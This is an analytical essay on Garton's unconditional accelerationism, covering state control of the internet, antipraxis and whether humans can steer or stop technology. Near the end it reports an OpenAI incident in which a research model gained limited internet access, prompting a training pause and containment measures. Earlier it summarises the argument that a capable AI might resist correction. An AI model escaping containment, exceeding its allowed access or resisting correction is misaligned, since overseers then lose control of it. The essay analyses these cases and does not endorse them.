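In Palladium's *Singapore Is Failing at Digital Sovereignty* (2020), Garton and Brandon Cheong compare two efficient, technocratic states. Singapore censors lightly, charging political sites a registration fee and attaching correction notices to false statements, but it leaves foreign media open. Young Singaporeans have therefore absorbed American arguments about race, including the phrase "Chinese privilege". In August 2019 an advertisement showed a Chinese actor with his face painted brown to play an Indian. The government treated an Indian couple's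 furious video reply as the greater threat to racial harmony, and a public backlash followed. Garton and Cheong think such politics will break the state's "monopoly on discourse production". They admit that hard data is scarce. A handful of online scandals is weak evidence that a government that had outlasted many others will lose this control.

China blocks the main Western platforms and cultivates its own. Garton and Cheong call this an "industrial policy of the public sphere", comparable to a tariff that shelters local factories. Many Chinese users still get around the block, but Garton and Cheong say foreign sites rarely shape these users' view of the world. Online disputes have a potential for "limitless amplification", but continual state intervention keeps them within bounds. In cybernetic terms, this is negative feedback holding positive feedback in check, and Garton and Cheong judge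 it "likely, quite effective".

The theory behind the policy comes partly from Schmitt, Garton's old opponent. *Jiang Shigong on Empire* (2019), published by Reading the China Dream, describes Jiang, the subject of Garton's other Palladium article, as a Beijing law professor and defender of state power with a "Schmittian" view of empire. On Garton and Cheong's reading, Jiang's argument implies, as Schmitt would have said, that someone must finally decide what the public may debate. In *Leviathan Rots*, Schmitt's sovereign could not be kept within limits. Here a government follows similar advice, yet by Garton's own account it maintains a lively intellectual world within the limits it sets.

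So Garton changed his mind about what a state can do. The article has a co-author, and it calls the benefits of China's policy "not moral justifications". But it ends with the authors' own recommendation that the West adopt public oversight of cyberspace and a policy to "effectively govern its own public sphere". In 2017, Garton would have called that another restoration of Hobbes. He could still believe that the state form will eventually decay, but that prediction has no date, so a state that contains the process for fifty years doesn't count against it.

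Events since then have mostly supported Garton's later view. Sadik (2026), in *The Splinternet and Fractured Digital World*, reports that Iran cut its 96 million people off from the internet for 88 days during this year's war, and that digital businesses collapsed as a result. A state can evidently still shut such a network down if it is willing to accept the damage. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Open Internet Was Always American. Now It's a Weapon*, the second Trump administration treats AI and chips as instruments of national power.

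Sadik points out that states now rent much of their computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which is the best recent evidence for Garton's earlier view. A ministry that can't work without a private company's servers has lost some of its independence. But the company's buildings, bank accounts and staff are within reach of some government's police, usually America's. Weaker states therefore lose power, and a good part of it goes to a stronger state.

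## What is left of human control over technology

Garton argues that no one can steer the process, whether a state, a party, a profession or a company with good engineers. He first argued this in "Acceleration without Conditions", posted on 8 March 2017, where he accuses both left and right accelerationists of wanting control. He calls the right's concern with control "Yudkowskian".

### The tool and its master

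Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI much more intelligent than people could destroy them without hating them, simply by pursuing goals incompatible with their survival. He helped start the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Engineers can correct a weak system when it goes wrong, but a system far more capable than they are might resist correction, so they would have to get its goals right, and check that they had, before it became that capable.

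The designers of the patchwork set themselves much the same problem. They want a sovereign that nobody can overrule, so they have to arrange its incentives in advance and hope it keeps behaving well. Garton's adjective therefore fits them, even if it sounds odd applied to people who say they welcome the explosion.

Garton names trade, social media and artificial intelligence as cases of the tool that overthrows its master. "Overthrows" could mean that the tool has effects its master never wanted, which is plainly true of social media. It could also mean that the master can no longer change the tool or stop using it, but the examples support this reading less well. Kings who encouraged trade to increase tax revenue did end up in debt to merchants, but Philip II of Spain defaulted on his bankers four times and they kept lending to him. Garton's own later article about China describes a government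 that keeps social media within limits.

Garton and Yudkowsky are closer on AI than the insult suggests, since both expect a powerful system to escape its makers' control by default. Yudkowsky concludes that people should stop building such systems until they know how to control them, while Garton thinks it is a mistake to want control at all.

### Antipraxis

In June 2017 Garton proposed "antipraxis" in opposition to praxis, the Marxist term for action guided by theory. He claims that the accumulation of capital and the growing complexity of society exceed any agent's power to regulate them. In his view, the question "What is to be done?", the title of Lenin's 1902 pamphlet, no longer applies because it assumes that someone has this power. A person may do as she wishes, as long as she understands that "the primary ends that are served are not her own".

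Readers often take this as advice to do nothing. In passages that Neon Vagabond excerpts, Garton calls that "perhaps the most numbly tedious answer of all", because someone who says "Do nothing" has still accepted the question and issued an instruction. Xenogothic attributes some of the confusion to Land, whose "horrorism" does recommend doing nothing. Making things worse on purpose is no better, because it is another plan for directing events. Garton's replies are "Do what thou wilt", a motto of the occultist Aleister Crowley, and "Let go". He associates them with the freedom to pursue whatever seems good or interesting when there is no promised land to work towards.

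His allies have narrowed the idea in different ways. Colquhoun describes antipraxis as "de-institutionalised practice", action that doesn't wait for a party or movement to approve it. Edmund Berger, who wrote the post on praxis at Synthetic Zero, prefers to say that the position opposes *collective* intervention. He does not object to individuals who trade outside the law or build tools for private communication. Berger also argues for Garton's opening claim, which Garton mostly just asserts.

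### A hundred homeostats

Berger takes his evidence from Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics. Ashby built homeostats, electrical devices that keep changing their own settings until they reach a stable state. When he wired several together, each one's changes disturbed the others. Four fully connected homeostats, with twenty-five possible states each, could settle in a couple of seconds. By the same reasoning, a hundred would take far longer than the age of the universe, because the number of joint states rises from 25⁴, or 390,625, to 25¹⁰⁰, a number with 140 digits.

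Berger concludes that a planner can stabilise a society only by reducing its variety, which would mean restricting the movement of people, goods and money and blocking new technology. He also cites the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam, who thinks that as societies grow more complex, each manager can supervise fewer people, so control passes down to smaller firms and finally to individuals.

The result about the hundred homeostats depends on connecting every device to every other. If Ashby had divided them into twenty-five separate groups of four, each group would have settled in a couple of seconds, and the whole set in under a minute even if the groups took turns. Real institutions fall between these extremes. Officials can set safety standards for aircraft, for example, without settling fishing quotas first. Berger says that modular and decentralised planning will fail too, but he offers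 no calculation for either. He is more convincing about systems in which nearly everything is connected, as it was in banking in 2008.

Another commenter on Berger's post doubted that we can learn much about people from homeostats. The human brain is enormously complex, yet people have always managed one another without understanding it, by relying on simple cues. These cues work as long as the surroundings stay much the same, so complexity alone doesn't defeat control, but novelty does. This objection helps Garton more than the homeostats do, because an accelerating process produces novelty faster and faster.

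Land also argues, in his 2017 introduction, that decisions take time and acceleration leaves less of it. Suppose a law takes two years to pass. If the technology it covers changes every five years, the law will be useful for about three years. If the technology changes every six months, the law will be four generations late. Legislators can sometimes avoid this by regulating something that changes more slowly, for example by making companies pay for the harm their products do, regardless of how the products work. But Land has identified a real weakness, and it doesn't depend on capital being intelligent.

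### Control, influence and the power to stop

All of these arguments treat three kinds of control as one. Full control would mean choosing where the process ends up and getting it there. Partial influence means changing its speed or direction. The power to stop means halting some part of it, perhaps without knowing where it should go instead. Garton is right that nobody has full control, but few of his opponents claim that anyone does. He needs to show that people also lack the other two powers, or that those powers don't matter.

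Human interventions may matter a great deal even when they can't stop a runaway process. A deviation of 8 that grows by 50% at each step passes 460 after ten steps. If someone reduces the growth to 30% a step, the deviation still runs away, but it reaches only about 110. Positive feedback also amplifies the effects of small interventions, so it is a poor reason for calling human agency unimportant, as Garton does. It is a better reason for humility, because people who intervene in a runaway process may not know which way they are pushing it.

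Collective interventions have sometimes worked. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Nearly every state eventually joined, and the layer is recovering. The case was favourable because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were within reach, and AI and carbon are unlikely to be as easy. Still, Berger says that collective intervention will become "all but impossible" as complexity rises, and the ozone agreement came fairly late in that rise. He also objects that blocking the process could only be "despotic in the extreme", an objection he would not need if blocking it were impossible.

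Mark Fisher's comparison of the economy with the weather has the same fault. In lectures that Colquhoun quotes, Fisher said that no one, capitalists included, could will away the crisis of 2008, although it existed only because of human beings. On this view, experts can forecast crises and profit from them but can't change them at a fundamental level. Yet Colquhoun also complains that governments of any party would have bailed out the banks. The bailouts gave no one control of the economy, but they changed who lost money and probably prevented a worse slump, just as people can limit a storm's damage without controlling the storm.

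So Garton's claim about "What is to be done?" looks doubtful. To ask the question, one need only believe that some actions have better effects than others. A nurse can ask it about her patient without believing that she can redirect medicine. Wielgosz (2024), in *Anty-polityka i Zewnętrze*, a Polish study of unconditional accelerationism, follows Garton in treating the question as an attempt to control the uncontrollable. But the study also cites the blogger Adam Fitchett, who held that being part of a machine one doesn't control is different from having no agency. If Fitchett is right, people can still ask the question at the scale where they have agency.

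Garton could answer that he meant the Leninist question of how to remake a whole society. That would give him a reasonable case against certain revolutionaries, but not against someone who wants to regulate a chemical. He would also have trouble with his conclusion that a person who can't affect history may do as she wishes, because she still has obligations to the people she can affect. Garton seems partly aware of this, since his unconditional accelerationist pursues what she thinks is "good and right", and to do that she has to work out what is.

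His remark that the ends served are not the person's own is true of some actions. A programmer may give her code away to free people from large companies, and those companies may then build their products on it. But when the nurse's patient recovers, the nurse has achieved what she intended, even if the hospital's owners also gain from her work.

Believing that nothing can be done carries a further danger. Colquhoun quotes the critic Steven Shaviro, who wrote that Marx's analysis of capitalism succeeds so well that it "seems to offer no point of escape". The more people see the world in its terms, the less they can imagine anything else. Garton's theory could have the same effect. If enough people came to think that collective action was useless, fewer would attempt it, the attempts would fail more often, and the theory would look truer. This would also be positive feedback, but people could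 interrupt it by changing their minds.

### Whoever has a strategy

In *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis*, O'Sullivan counts the philosopher Ray Brassier among the thinkers Land inspired, but Brassier also made the best-known objection to Land's politics. He argued that Land's approach had tactics, meaning particular moves against whatever blocks the process, but no strategy, meaning a purpose that would guide the choice of moves. According to Brassier, someone without a strategy will end up working for someone who has one.

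One of Berger's readers turned this against the unconditional branch in March 2017, within weeks of Garton's first essay. If nobody openly steers the accelerating process, the reader wrote, people should expect "some remaining sequestered human cabal" to steer it without their knowledge. Berger replied that critics who complain about ceding power to alien forces have missed the point, because in the theory those forces already have it. But in the same reply he calls capitalism a parasite on these forces that tries to "contain and steer them". So by his own account there is an attempt to steer, and antipraxis removes some of the people who might have resisted it.

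Colquhoun defends the theory by arguing that accelerationists are observing that capitalism works through catastrophe, and that it is a confusion to treat this as a statement of what people should do. He adds that knowing how indifferent the economy is to us can free us to consider actions we would otherwise have ignored. This is a fair defence of the theory's truth, because a description can be accurate however badly people behave after reading it. But it doesn't answer Brassier, who was asking what happens to people who act on the theory. Descriptions change what people do even when they contain no instructions, just as people who believe a flood forecast will move their furniture upstairs without being told to.

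The defence also fits Garton badly. "Let go" is advice, and he wants to celebrate the process and intensify it. People can celebrate a process they can't affect, but they can't intensify it. If they can raise the growth of the deviation from 50% a step to 60%, then presumably other people can hold it to 40%, and the process is open to influence after all.

In *Fragment on the Event of “Unconditional Acceleration”* (2018), Colquhoun, writing as Xenogothic, argues that readers of Deleuze and Guattari's call to "accelerate the process" gave far too much power to the "we" who would do the accelerating. For Colquhoun, the task is to enter the process and become worthy of it. This draws on Nietzsche's love of fate, in which a person affirms what happens to her instead of merely putting up with it. Colquhoun's answer is consistent, but it turns a claim about history into an ethic that prescribes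 how individuals should live.

According to Wielgosz's study, no one in the group recommended passivity, and people who immerse themselves in capitalism can reprogram some of its main mechanisms toward left-wing politics if they have a suitable strategy. Wielgosz admits that this looks like a return to the traditional left. This position also includes most of what Brassier wanted.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that appeared in 2022, never had this difficulty. Its supporters urge people to build AI quickly and resist restrictions on it, and they expect humanity to benefit, for instance by ending poverty. Garton neither asks this of his readers nor promises them such benefits. He and e/acc's supporters both scorn Yudkowsky's caution and tend to describe progress as something larger than human wishes, but these similarities don't show that he influenced the movement.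 *Accelerationism and Political Violence* connects e/acc with "unconditional accelerationism", but it credits that idea to Land, so it isn't evidence of Garton's influence either.

### Eleven days without training

An unrelated case from nine years after Garton's essays is a harder test than any of his own examples. In "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), OpenAI reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company says its most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection. The document also describes a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

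Garton's critics can point out that OpenAI, a company at the front of the AI race, reports stopping after an incident and then setting conditions for continuing. This suggests that people there had the power to stop and some influence over what followed. The example also bears on Land's argument about time, because an engineer with the right switch can respond in less than a minute, even though a legislature may need two years to respond to a new technology.

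Garton could reply that the model had reached the internet before anyone halted it, and that the halt lasted eleven days. A pause at one company does not bind its competitors, and a company that stays idle while others train stronger models risks losing customers and staff. He might also note that, according to OpenAI, its strongest models continually test the containment, so the company relies on the models it is supposed to control to find out whether they can escape.

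The critics have the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether anyone can interrupt the development of AI, because OpenAI reports a pause. But the company resumed within two weeks, under new limits, so the episode doesn't show what a company would do if it could find no safeguard that worked while its rivals carried on. It also doesn't show that anyone could halt the whole industry, which would take an agreement between competing companies and governments.

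The pause also blurs Garton's contrast between controlling the process and letting it accelerate. The governor of a steam engine, one of Land's models of negative feedback, reduces the steam when the engine runs too fast. Owners fitted governors so that an engine could drive a mill all day without shaking itself to pieces, not because they wanted less power. The limits OpenAI describes may do something similar for AI training.
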